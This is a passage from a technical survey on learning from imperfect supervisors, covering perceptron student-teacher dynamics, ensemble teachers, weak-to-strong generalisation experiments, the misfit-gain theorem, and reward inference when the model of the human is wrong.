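| Student, 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Student, 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Student, 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Student, 1.2 | 1.29 | 0.99 |

At very low rates, the student's weights approach the true rule exactly, and the remaining error of 0.30 comes entirely from output noise. Miyoshi and Okada report that the student outperforms its teacher at rates below 0.58; the formula gives 0.59. The student's output is noisier than the teacher's, so this comparison slightly understates how well the student does. Without output noise, the student would outperform the teacher at any rate below two thirds.

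### How a slow student overtakes its teacher

The student starts with random weights and at first performs worse than its teacher. Early in training it turns away from the teacher, because the two respond in opposite ways to the teacher's old outputs. Miyoshi and Okada report that a student with a learning rate of 0.3 overtakes its teacher after 4.4 examples per weight, although solving their equations gives a figure closer to 4.6. With a learning rate of 1.2, the student is always worse than its teacher.

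The slow student's weights are in effect a running average of the teacher's weights over roughly the last 1/η examples per weight. During that time the teacher replaces its old errors with new ones. The overlap between its present error vector and an earlier one decays as e^(−μα), so with μ = 1 only 5% of it is left after three examples per weight. A student with a learning rate of 0.3 averages over about three examples per weight, and one with a rate of 0.01 over about a hundred. Without output noise, the student's error at low rates is proportional to the rate, at about 0.15η.

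A small learning rate also makes training slower. The gap between the student's error and its final level eventually shrinks as e^(−η(2 − η)α). Shrinking it to about a third takes two more examples per weight at η = 0.3, but 50 at η = 0.01.

In this model, a student can have a low true error even though it imitates its teacher poorly. At a rate of 0.3, its true error is 0.07, while its imitation error without output noise is 0.41. As the rate approaches zero, the true error vanishes and the imitation error approaches the teacher error of 0.25. In this limit, the difference between the student's and teacher's outputs is exactly the teacher's error.

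The teacher could make a similar gain on its own. If it lowered its learning rate to 0.3, its error without output noise would fall from 0.25 to 0.04, below the student's 0.07. It could also average its past weights. Miyoshi and Okada show in *Statistical Mechanics of Linear and Nonlinear Time-Domain Ensemble Learning* that the average of a linear learner's weights at many widely separated times equals the true rule. With a learning rate of 1 and equal noise in the outputs of teacher and learner, this cuts the learner's error to a quarter. Averaging any number of separate learners at the same time only halves it, because they all trained on the same examples and share part of their errors.

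### What the averaging requires

Averaging removes the teacher's errors only if they scatter randomly around the true rule. If the foreman's scale read 20 kg too heavy, even the slowest trainee's estimates would end up 20 kg too high. The teacher's weights must also keep changing. If the teacher stopped learning, the student would converge to the teacher's last weights, including their errors, and the student's error without output noise would average 0.25.

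Even a teacher with unbiased labels may have weights that fluctuate around the wrong values. Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains*, studied learners that take steps of constant size. If the loss is quadratic, as in the linear model, the long-run average of the weights is the best solution. For other losses, the average generally differs from the best solution by an amount roughly proportional to the step size, and a slow student of such a teacher would inherit this error. Dieuleveut and colleagues remove most of it by training at two step sizes, one twice the other. They double the average weights from the smaller step size and subtract the average from the larger one, which cancels the part of the error proportional to the step size.

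### A true rule that neither can represent

Urakami and colleagues test the result on a teacher that keeps moving for a different reason. The true rule is the unlearnable non-monotonic one with a width of 0.5, and its labels contain no noise. The teacher and student are ordinary perceptrons trained by perceptron learning. Urakami and colleagues reverse all the rule's answers so that good students point mostly in the same direction as its weights. The lowest possible error is still 29%, at an overlap of 0.905. The teacher ends up circling the true rule at an overlap of 0.76, with an error of 31%.

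The teacher's learning rate was 0.1. A student with a rate of 1 was never better than its teacher. Students with rates of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01 temporarily did better than the teacher, but all of them ended with the teacher's error. The students with rates of 0.05 and 0.01 reached the lowest possible error twice, each time at an overlap of 0.905. Their overlap first rose past this value towards 1, where the error is 38%, and then fell back through it to 0.76.

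The student's lead over its teacher disappears because ±1 labels carry no information about the length of the weights. In the linear model, training makes A·J equal to A·B, and the student can still have a better direction if its error vector is shorter. In perceptron learning, the average step along the true rule is proportional to the teacher's overlap with the true rule minus the student's. Once the length of the student's weights is steady, this difference must be zero, so the student has the same overlap as its teacher and therefore the same error.

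The student can temporarily lead the teacher because the length of the student's weight vector is not steady at first. A slow student starts with weights that are long compared with its steps, and these initial weights, which are useless, shrink as it learns. While they shrink, the student's overlap can rise above the teacher's even though the average step already points back. The lead ends once the weights have shrunk in proportion to the steps.

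The unlearnable rule is therefore only part of the explanation. It keeps the teacher moving, but the student's training rule removes the lead. Hara and Miyoshi (2016), in *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Ensemble Teacher Learning through a Novel Perceptron Learning Rule*, found the same limit when the true rule was an ordinary perceptron that the student could represent.

### Several fixed teachers

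If the teachers do not move, a student can still average over several of them. Miyoshi and Okada, in *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning for Ensemble Teachers*, analysed a linear student that takes its labels from K linear teachers, in turn or at random. The teachers' weights have length 1, with an overlap of R with the true rule and of q with one another. The disagreement among the teachers is

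V = (1 − q)(K − 1)/K

which is the mean squared distance between a teacher's weights and the average of them all. Without output noise, the formulas for the student's final error simplify to

error = (1 − R) − V × (1 − η)/(2 − η)

The first term is the error of each teacher, and the second is the net effect of having several. The average of the teachers has an error ½V lower than a single teacher's, but switching between them makes the student fluctuate, which adds ½V × η/(2 − η), where η is the learning rate. These two effects cancel at η = 1, where the second term changes sign.

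The table gives the student's errors for teachers with R = 0.7 and q = 0.49.

| Student's learning rate | One teacher | Three teachers | Unlimited teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The reversal has a geometric explanation. At a learning rate of 1, each update makes the student agree exactly with the current teacher on the current input. At a lower rate, the student moves only part of the way, so its weights combine what it has learned from the different teachers. At a higher rate, it overshoots, and the more the teachers disagree, the further it moves each time the teacher changes.

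The variety of the teachers matters as much as their number. If their errors are independent, the overlap q between any two teachers is R², which is 0.49 here, and a student with a very low learning rate and unlimited teachers learns the exact direction of the true rule. Its remaining error of 0.045 arises only because its outputs are 30% too small. Each teacher's weight vector has length 1 but a component of only 0.7 along the true rule, and averaging removes the rest. If the teachers shared more of their errors, with q = 0.8, the same student would have an error of 0.20 and an overlap of 0.78 with the true rule.

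The student also has to switch teachers often enough to benefit from having several. In Miyoshi and Okada's *Effect of Slow Switching in On-line Learning for Ensemble Teachers* (2008), the student stays with each teacher for a while before moving to the next. At a learning rate of 0.3, earlier teachers keep 55% of their influence after a stay of two examples per weight, and 22% after a stay of five. The number of teachers therefore matters less as the stays get longer. Above a learning rate of 1, additional teachers still increase the student's error, and longer stays reduce it.

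Averaging the labels before training avoids the error caused by switching between teachers. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes the standard form of multi-teacher distillation, in which engineers combine the teachers' predictions into one signal before training the student. If the teachers are fixed, linear and noiseless, the combined signal is also a fixed linear rule, and the student converges to it at any learning rate between 0 and 2. Every teacher must label every input, whereas the switching student needs only one label per input.

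### Teachers with yes-or-no answers

When all parties give ±1 answers, the benefit of several fixed teachers depends on the student's training rule. Utsumi, Miyoshi and Okada (2007), in *Statistical Mechanics of Nonlinear On-line Learning for Ensemble Teachers*, compared Hebbian and perceptron learning with an ordinary perceptron as the true rule. A Hebbian student ends up with an overlap of

R / √(q + (1 − q)/K)

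at any learning rate. With R = 0.7 and q = 0.49, its error is 25% with one teacher, 17% with three and 10% with ten, and it approaches zero as the number grows. The growth of the Hebbian student's weights prevents a reversal at high rates.

A perceptron student ends up with an error of 25% however many teachers it has. If its learning rate is low, its error first falls below 25%, then rises back to it. The minimum is lower when the teachers are more numerous and more varied and the learning rate is lower.

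According to Hara and Miyoshi, the failure occurs because a perceptron student learns nothing from teachers that agree with it. Their remedy is to add a margin, so that the student also updates when it agrees with the teacher but the student's weighted sum is smaller than a threshold. A threshold of zero gives perceptron learning, and an infinite one gives Hebbian learning. They tested one to eight teachers with R = 0.8 and q = 0.6. Even with a threshold of 0.1, adding teachers lowered the final error, and larger thresholds increased the benefit.

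### Several teachers that keep moving

Hirama and Hukushima (2008), in *On-line Learning of an Unlearnable True Teacher through Mobile Ensemble Teachers*, asked whether the number of teachers or their movement matters more. They trained the teachers on the same non-monotonic rule that Urakami and colleagues used, until the teachers were circling it steadily. The student then learned either from teachers that continued to learn or from teachers frozen at that point.

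Combining the frozen teachers helped little because they had learned from the same examples and were too similar. Their overlap with one another was 0.91, compared with 0.58 if their errors had been independent. A Hebbian student taught by an unlimited number of frozen teachers reaches an overlap of only 0.80 with the true rule, and its error is about 30%, one percentage point below that of its teachers.

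The Hebbian student's overlap approaches 1 even with a single moving teacher, because the teacher makes many different errors over time and the student's weights average them out. As the overlap rises toward 1, the student's error reaches the 29% minimum.

But the student's error then rises again to 38%, well above its teachers' 31%. The student has averaged away its teachers' errors of direction, and some of those errors happened to improve their answers.

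A perceptron student ends with the same error as its teachers whether they are fixed or moving, but its temporary lead over them is much larger when they move. A slow student of a single moving teacher reaches a lower error than a student with an unlimited number of fixed teachers, and it stays at that 29% minimum for some time. This would make it easier to stop training at the right moment than with Hebbian learning, but Hirama and Hukushima had no method for recognising that moment.

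## A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones, and the large models usually ended up more accurate than their teachers. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalisation. They used the experiment as a stand-in for a problem they expect in the future, when people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

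A weak model that has finished training keeps making the same mistakes, so its student cannot average them out as it could with a moving teacher. But Burns and colleagues hoped that a large student might already be able to do the task from pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, so that the weak labels would only need to indicate which task to do.

### How much of the gap the student recovers

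Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model on true labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on these weak labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling for what the student could achieve. Their measure is

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy on true test labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

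The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, which required finding the best move, students of the smallest teachers recovered almost nothing, while students only slightly larger than their teachers could recover over 40%. On reward modelling, students recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%.

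Some simple changes to training helped on particular tasks. One was to add a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Another was to train a series of increasingly large models, each on the labels of the one before. This helped on chess, but it helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

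The students also copied some of their teachers' errors. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training examples. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the recovery on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires true labels. Larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them.

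Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their test may be easier than the real problem. Pretraining text comes from people, so it contains many examples of human-level performance but may contain few of superhuman performance. Future models will also probably know in detail how people judge things, which could make human errors easier to copy than those of a small language model.

### Later experiments

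A student that does well on the teacher's own kind of data may not do as well on other data. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on the labels of models with 1 to 1.7 billion, then tested them on comparisons from other datasets meant to measure the same quality. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset used for training, but by only 0.52 on another. Keeping the student's internal representations close to the pretrained ones improved transfer overall, although one student trained this way was still 2.61 points worse than its teacher on a new dataset. The recovery measure also becomes unstable when the teacher is nearly as good as the ceiling, and one student's measured recovery was 1,537.5% of the gap.

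The largest reported improvement came from AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a test with a teacher of half a billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%.

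However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a score based on true labels each time. They could therefore use true labels to choose between methods, but not for training. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on other tasks, and one worked on both mathematics and coding, the other only on mathematics. When one of the agents' best methods was tried on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with the company's own training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

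Other recent methods change what the student learns from. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher's internal states to predict which of its labels are correct, and trains the student only on those. *Allspark* (2026) describes methods that transfer only what a weak model learned in its latest training. One of them scores each of the student's answers by the logarithm of the ratio of the weak model's probability for that answer after the training to its probability before. Any bias the weak model had before the training cancels out in the ratio.

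### Why the gain can equal the misfit

A student may also beat its teacher because it cannot express some of the teacher's mistakes. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a theorem about the student's misfit, its imitation error after training.

Suppose an animal's height and girth determine its weight, and a trainee at the cattle market fits a linear rule to these two measurements. Her foreman makes two kinds of mistake. He gives girth the wrong importance, which causes a root-mean-square error of 12 kg, and he is swayed by coat colour, which causes a root-mean-square error of 16 kg. Colour is unrelated to the measurements, so the mean squared errors add up to 144 + 256 = 400. His overall root-mean-square error is therefore 20 kg, and his teacher error is ½ × 400 = 200.

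With unlimited labels, the trainee copies his mistake about girth because her rule can express it. The effect of colour looks like random scatter to her, and it averages out. Her true error is ½ × 144 = 72 and her misfit is ½ × 256 = 128. She has improved on the foreman by 200 − 72 = 128, exactly her misfit. The three typical distances form a right triangle:

```
   foreman
      |\
      | \
   16 |  \ 20
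      |   \
      |    \
      +-----+
 trainee 12  true rule
```

The bottom side lies within the set of rules that the trainee can represent. Her rule is the closest in that set to the foreman's, so the line between the two meets the set at a right angle.

For the general proof, let S be the set of rules the student can represent. Assume that S contains the true rule f, and that S is convex, which means that a blend of any two of its rules is also in S. Let s be the rule in S with the smallest imitation error. If the student moved a small fraction u of the way from s towards f, it would stay in S, and its mean squared distance from the teacher t would change by

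−2u E[(t − s)(f − s)] + u² E[(f − s)²]

This change cannot be negative, because s is already as close to the teacher as possible. For very small u the first term dominates, so E[(t − s)(f − s)] must be zero or negative. Now write t − f as (t − s) − (f − s), square it, halve it and average:

teacher error = misfit + true error − E[(t − s)(f − s)]

The last term can only add to the right-hand side, so

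true error ≤ teacher error − misfit

The gain is therefore at least the misfit. If S is linear, the student could also move directly away from f without leaving S, so the average must be zero and the gain equals the misfit. S is linear when engineers freeze a pretrained network and train only a linear last layer.

Calculating the misfit requires only the outputs of the teacher and the student. One can use it to measure the student's improvement without true labels only if the true rule is in S, and one cannot confirm this from the weak labels.

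Charikar and colleagues tested the prediction on small artificial networks, where the gain matched the misfit closely. They also trained models to predict properties of molecules and, for one property, compared students of eight different teachers. The students' predicted errors, calculated as the teacher's error minus the misfit, ranged from 0.90 to 1.20, while their actual errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24. Every student gained 0.04 to 0.17 less than its misfit, but the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest actual error. Choosing a student this way still requires true labels to measure the teachers' errors, and one could use the same labels to test the students directly.

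The original theorem covers squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to a wider family of losses, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They also relaxed the convexity requirement for classifiers by letting the student be a blend of k models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows.

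### When misfit is a poor guide

The trainee inherits all of the foreman's mistake about girth. If she also considered coat colour, she would inherit the foreman's mistake about that too, and her misfit and gain would both be zero. A more flexible student can therefore do worse than a less flexible one if the extra flexibility only lets it express more of the teacher's errors. A student that can express all of them has the same constant error as one that matches a biased teacher in linear regression.

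If the true rule is outside S, the student also filters out some of what the teacher gets right. Suppose muscle density changes an animal's weight by a typical 20 kg, independently of the other factors. The foreman judges this effect correctly, but the trainee does not know about it. Her true error is now ½ × (144 + 400) = 272, which is worse than his 200, even though her misfit has risen to ½ × (256 + 400) = 328.

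Charikar and colleagues saw the same thing when they swapped the two models in their synthetic experiments, making the model with the better representation the teacher. The student's misfit then measured how much accuracy it lost. The roles could also reverse without a deliberate swap when there was little pretraining data. In that case, a two-layer network learned a better representation than an eight-layer one, so the larger network was in effect the weaker model.

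Charikar and colleagues prove a weaker version of the theorem for true rules slightly outside S. If the best rule in S has a mean squared error of ε, their bound on the student's error grows by an amount proportional to √ε. Training on a limited number of labels adds further terms to the bound, and these shrink slowly, as one over the fourth root of the number of labels.

### Stopping before the student copies the teacher

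Large language models can probably express most of a small model's mistakes, so the theorem does not fully explain Burns and colleagues' results. Another explanation is that students learn the useful part of the labels first.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses this setting using two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the output weights are trained. The teacher has a limited number of hidden units but is otherwise trained perfectly on the true rule. The student has infinitely many hidden units and learns from the teacher's outputs, which it would copy exactly if it trained forever.

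The student learns smooth components of the teacher's output faster than finely varying ones. After training time T, it has learned a share 1 − exp(−ψT) of each component, where ψ is larger for smoother components. Much of the teacher's error is in the finely varying components, so the student can learn the true rule before it learns most of the error.

How much the student can gain follows from the way the teacher fits the true rule. Measure errors as mean squares, without the factor of one half, and scale the true rule so that its own mean square is 1. The teacher is the best least-squares fit that its hidden units allow, so its error is uncorrelated with its output. If this error is δ, the output must equal

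(1 − δ) f + a remainder uncorrelated with f

and the mean square of the remainder is δ(1 − δ). For δ = 0.01, the teacher reproduces 99% of the true rule. The missing 1% contributes only 0.01² = 0.0001 to its error, and the remainder contributes the other 0.0099. A student that learned the first part completely and none of the remainder would have an error of 0.0001, the square of its teacher's.

Oliveira and Paquette prove that the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's, no matter when training stops. They also show that a student can reach this bound, up to a constant factor, if the true rule has a single degree and the teacher is large enough to learn it. The degree measures how finely the rule varies, and is 1 for a linear rule and 2 for a quadratic one. If the rule has d inputs and degree k, and the teacher has d^a hidden units with a > k, the teacher's error is roughly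 d^(k − a). For a quadratic rule with 100 inputs and a teacher with a million hidden units, the teacher's error is on the order of 1/100 and the best student's is on the order of 1/10,000.

Training must stop after the student has learned components of degree k but before it learns those of degree a, near the limit of what the teacher can represent. Learning a component of degree g takes roughly d^(g+1) time, so with many inputs there is a long interval between the two. The student's error is close to the square of the teacher's at the start of this interval and rises as training continues. By the end, the student has copied the remainder and lost most of its advantage over the teacher.

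A student may improve less on its teacher when the rule has several components. Suppose a rule is mostly quadratic, with a small component of degree 4 that contributes about 1/d of its mean square. A teacher with d³ hidden units learns the quadratic part but misses almost all of the rest. Its error is of order 1/d, and so is its student's at every stopping time, because the teacher's labels lack the missing component. A teacher with d⁵ hidden units can learn both parts, but the best stopping time for the student may differ between them. By the time the student has learned a very small component of degree 4, it has also started to copy the teacher's errors. In Oliveira and Paquette's example, a teacher error of about d⁻³ leads to a best student error of about d⁻⁵, instead of the d⁻⁶ that squaring the teacher's error would give.

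These results come from formulas that approximate the random networks when the number of inputs is large. Oliveira and Paquette have not proved that the approximation holds for the networks themselves, but their simulations with 8, 16 and 28 inputs closely matched the formulas.

Students that learn their own features can also correct their teachers. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study images that contain easy clues, hard clues or both. The weak teacher recognises only easy clues, so it guesses when an image has only hard ones. But it correctly labels images with both kinds, and the student can learn the hard clues from these. In their simulations, the teacher was 85% accurate. A student with 20,000 labels became almost perfectly accurate early in training, even on images its teacher had mislabelled, then got worse as it began to fit the wrong labels. With 2,000 labels,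 the student ended up more accurate than its teacher even after fitting every label. With 75, it did no better than the teacher.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds that in linear regression, a student can outperform a teacher of the same form without a penalty or early stopping, if it is trained on an intermediate number of teacher labels. With too many labels, it copies the teacher. Wu and colleagues show that a student can also filter out the noise left over from its teacher's training, because it learns some directions much more slowly than others.

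### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher

If the student filters out some of its teacher's errors, the teacher's accuracy is a poor predictor of how useful its labels are. The table adds two foremen to the cattle-market example and leaves out muscle density. The trainee can reproduce the foremen's mistakes about girth but not their mistakes about coat colour.

| Foreman | Girth error | Colour error | Teacher error | Trainee's true error |
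|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 kg | 16 kg | 200 | 72 |
| Second | 16 kg | 12 kg | 200 | 128 |
| Third | 6 kg | 24 kg | 306 | 18 |

A less accurate supervisor can produce a more accurate student. Li and Cai analyse this for students whose outputs depend linearly on the labels, such as a last layer on a frozen network. In one of their examples, the supervisors have a mean squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures fit a supervisor error of 4 in one direction and 1 in another, with the student making an additional error of 2 even when trained on true labels. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3, lower than its supervisors', if it can express only the smaller supervisor error, and 2 + 4 = 6, higher than theirs, if it can express only the larger one.

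The same problem affects methods that combine several supervisors. A common approach gives more weight to accurate supervisors, so it would give the third foreman little influence. Li and Cai prove that the student's avoidable error can then be larger than under the best weighting by an arbitrarily large factor. Their experiments are all synthetic and do not show how often a supervisor's accuracy and value diverge in practice.

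### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

The table lists the supervisors' errors, but in practice one sees only their labels. In Li and Cai's example, one cannot tell from the labels whether a student beats its teacher, or which of two supervisors to choose. Each input consists of three independent coin tosses, u, z and v, each +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. The first supervisor's labels are 2u + z + v, and the second's are −2u + z − v. The true rule is either ½u + v or its negative, −½u − v.

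In both cases the student sees the same inputs and labels. It learns 2u + z from the first supervisor and −2u + z from the second. To get each mean squared error, subtract the true rule from the learned rule and add up the squares of the resulting coefficients.

| | True rule ½u + v | True rule −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of the first supervisor | 4.25 | 8.25 |
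| Second supervisor | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of the second supervisor | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight on the first supervisor | 5/8 | 3/8 |

If the true rule is ½u + v, training a student on the first supervisor's labels increases the error by 1. If the true rule is the opposite, training reduces the error by 3. The mean squared misfit is 1 for both students in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell the cases apart. The best mixture of the two supervisors gives the student an error of 2, but using the mixture suited to the other case gives an error of 3. Without true labels, the safest choice is to weight the supervisors equally, which gives an error of 2.25 in either case.

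### How many true labels settle the choice

A few true labels are enough to choose the mixture weights here because the weights affect only the student's coefficient for u. The best value of that coefficient is the average of u times the true label. If the true rule is ½u + v and the labels contain no noise, each product has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of 1, so choosing the weights from n true labels adds 1/n to the student's error on average. With four labels the added error is 0.25, the same as with equal weighting, and with 25 labels it is 0.04. If only these two rules were known to be possible, a single label would be enough to identify the true one.

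For m supervisors, there are at most m − 1 such averages to estimate, regardless of the student's number of parameters. Li and Cai show that the expected added error is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, and that knowing how the supervisors were trained can reduce it further. Choosing among ten supervisors can therefore take far fewer true labels than training a large student on true labels alone.

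Deciding whether a student will beat its supervisor requires true labels, and the number needed grows as the inverse square of the difference one wants to detect, so detecting half the difference takes four times as many. With several supervisors, the number also depends on how similar the unknown parts of the student-supervisor comparisons are. In Li and Cai's simulations, when all the comparisons depended on the same unknown quantity, about 100 labels were enough to get them all right 90% of the time, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When they depended on independent quantities, the number rose from 175 with 2 supervisors to 749 with 256.

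Randomly chosen labels can still miss rare inputs. If one animal in a thousand belongs to an unusual breed, 100 random weighings have a 90% chance of missing that breed. They would then give no information about which foreman to trust on it.

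## A reward learner that assumes the wrong model of the person

The students discussed so far could treat each label as the teacher's answer to the question they were learning. A reward learner sees people's choices, not their rewards, so it has to assume how a person with given wants would choose and use that assumption to infer the wants from the choices. If the assumption is wrong, the learner can predict every choice correctly and still be wrong about what the person wants.

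### From choices to rewards

The learner chooses the reward that makes the observed choices most probable under its model of the person, as in training a reward model. For comparisons between two answers, that model is usually Bradley–Terry. The inferred reward difference is then the natural logarithm of the odds that the person prefers one answer to the other, so a 73% preference for one answer implies a difference of about 1.

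Other learners infer rewards from what people do, through inverse reinforcement learning. The most common model of the person is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Here Q is the total reward the person can expect after that action, and β sets how reliably they pick the best one. Like Bradley–Terry, this model attributes every poor choice to chance.

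### Random mistakes

Suppose one answer's reward is higher by 1, so that raters prefer it 73% of the time, but a fifth of the labels flip at random, perhaps because raters click the wrong button. The better answer then wins 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 27% = 64% of comparisons. A learner that does not allow for the flips infers a difference of 0.57, so it ranks the answers correctly but underestimates the difference by nearly half.

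| True difference | Choices for the better answer | After 20% flips | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 1.39 |

The learner shrinks large differences more than small ones, so it can put answers in the wrong order if raters never compare them directly. Suppose answer A is 4 better than D, B is 3 better than D, and C is 1 better than D. Raters compare A with D, B with C, and C with D. The learner places A 1.32 above D and B 0.99 + 0.57 = 1.56 above D, so it ranks B over A.

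The remedy is to include the flips in the model. If χ is the flip rate and p is the Bradley–Terry probability of a choice, the probability of that choice becomes χ + (1 − 2χ)p. In simulations with random flips, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a relative error of 0.385 for a model of this kind and 0.381 for its own method, which gives less weight to suspicious comparisons.

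Raters can also be more erratic than the learner assumes even if they never misclick. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates this by dividing every reward difference by a temperature. Doubling the temperature halves the differences, so raters who labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time now do so 75% of the time. The learner still gets the whole order right, because every difference shrinks by the same factor.

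Random mistakes mainly increase the number of labels a learner needs. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) shows that flipping each label independently with probability χ scales the average training update by 1 − 2χ without reducing its noise. With 20% of labels flipped, the signal is 60% as strong, so a learner needs about 1/0.6² = 2.8 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. According to the paper, even a habit of favouring whichever answer comes first averages out if the answers are shown in random order.

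In experiments, reward learning still works with a good deal of this noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the results followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though slightly less closely. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models with different shares of random labels and tested them on a benchmark where guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half and 0.532 with all of them.

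### False beliefs that look like preferences

A mistaken belief pushes choices in one direction, so the errors it causes do not average out. Suppose a person plans a robot's route past a cliff, where each step has a reward of −1 and a fall has a reward of −100. The short route runs along the edge and takes 5 steps, while the long one takes 8. The ground is firm, so the short route is better by 3. But the person thinks it carries a 5% risk of a fall, which lowers its expected reward by 5. To them the short route is worth −10 and the long one −8, so under Bradley–Terry they choose the long route 88% of the time.

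The learner correctly models the ground as firm and assumes that the person knows it is firm. If its reward can depend only on the number of steps, the three extra steps have to account for the whole difference of 2 in their favour, so the learner infers that each step is worth +0.67 and that this person likes long walks. If the reward can also depend on the distance from the edge, the learner may infer instead that the person dislikes being near edges. The robot would then keep away from the cliff even where there is a railing.

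Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether people's feedback follows their beliefs in this way. Their 211 participants, mostly students at Arizona State University, all planned walks for a cartoon elf with the same goal of reaching a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers randomly assigned each participant pictures of dry grass or ice, and then a text describing the ground as either stable or slippery near the edges. Participants never saw the elf walk, so they could not learn from the results.

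After reading the text, participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path along the edge. They then gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two paths, dragging a path to a better position, and placing obstacles that forced a new plan. Shaheen and colleagues scored the feedback by how closely the paths resembled good paths for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

Participants who read that the ground was stable rated a slip as less likely, by 1.33 standard deviations in the grass group and 0.92 in the ice group. Their feedback shifted towards paths suited to stable ground by about one standard deviation in both groups. The change in perceived risk accounted for an estimated 0.59 of this shift in the grass group (95% interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 in the ice group (0.15 to 0.55), for an average of 0.46. The rest may have arisen because a single five-point rating measures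 beliefs poorly, or because some participants did what they thought the text called for.

The study found no detectable difference between the three kinds of feedback, so asking for corrections instead of comparisons would probably not remove the problem. Shaheen and colleagues did not train a reward model on the feedback, so they measured the shift in the labels but not the resulting error in a learned reward. The false belief was also unusually stark, and real misconceptions may be subtler.

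The learner's model of the environment can also be wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) finds that this adds an error term to the inferred reward, separate from the usual sampling error. People's beliefs also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling human error assumed that a person's way of acting stays fixed, which is untrue of anyone still learning the task.

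### When a nearly right model is good enough

No model of a person is exact, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which a small model error guarantees a small reward error. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and those the model gives for the same reward.

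The negative theorem covers tasks with continuous actions. For any assumed model and any fixed dataset, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every situation, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward exceeds half of its largest possible value.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner has to infer whether they prefer low or high numbers. This person likes low numbers but also likes numbers in an extremely narrow range around 1. The dataset contains one choice, the number 1, so the learner infers that they prefer high numbers. Because the range is so narrow, it barely affects the person's overall behaviour and they would almost never produce this dataset, and Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice.

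The positive theorem averages over the datasets that the person would actually produce. It assumes log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of a choice's probability, seen as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some constant c. An action that becomes less popular as a reward rises can then never become popular again. Under this condition,

average squared error of the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

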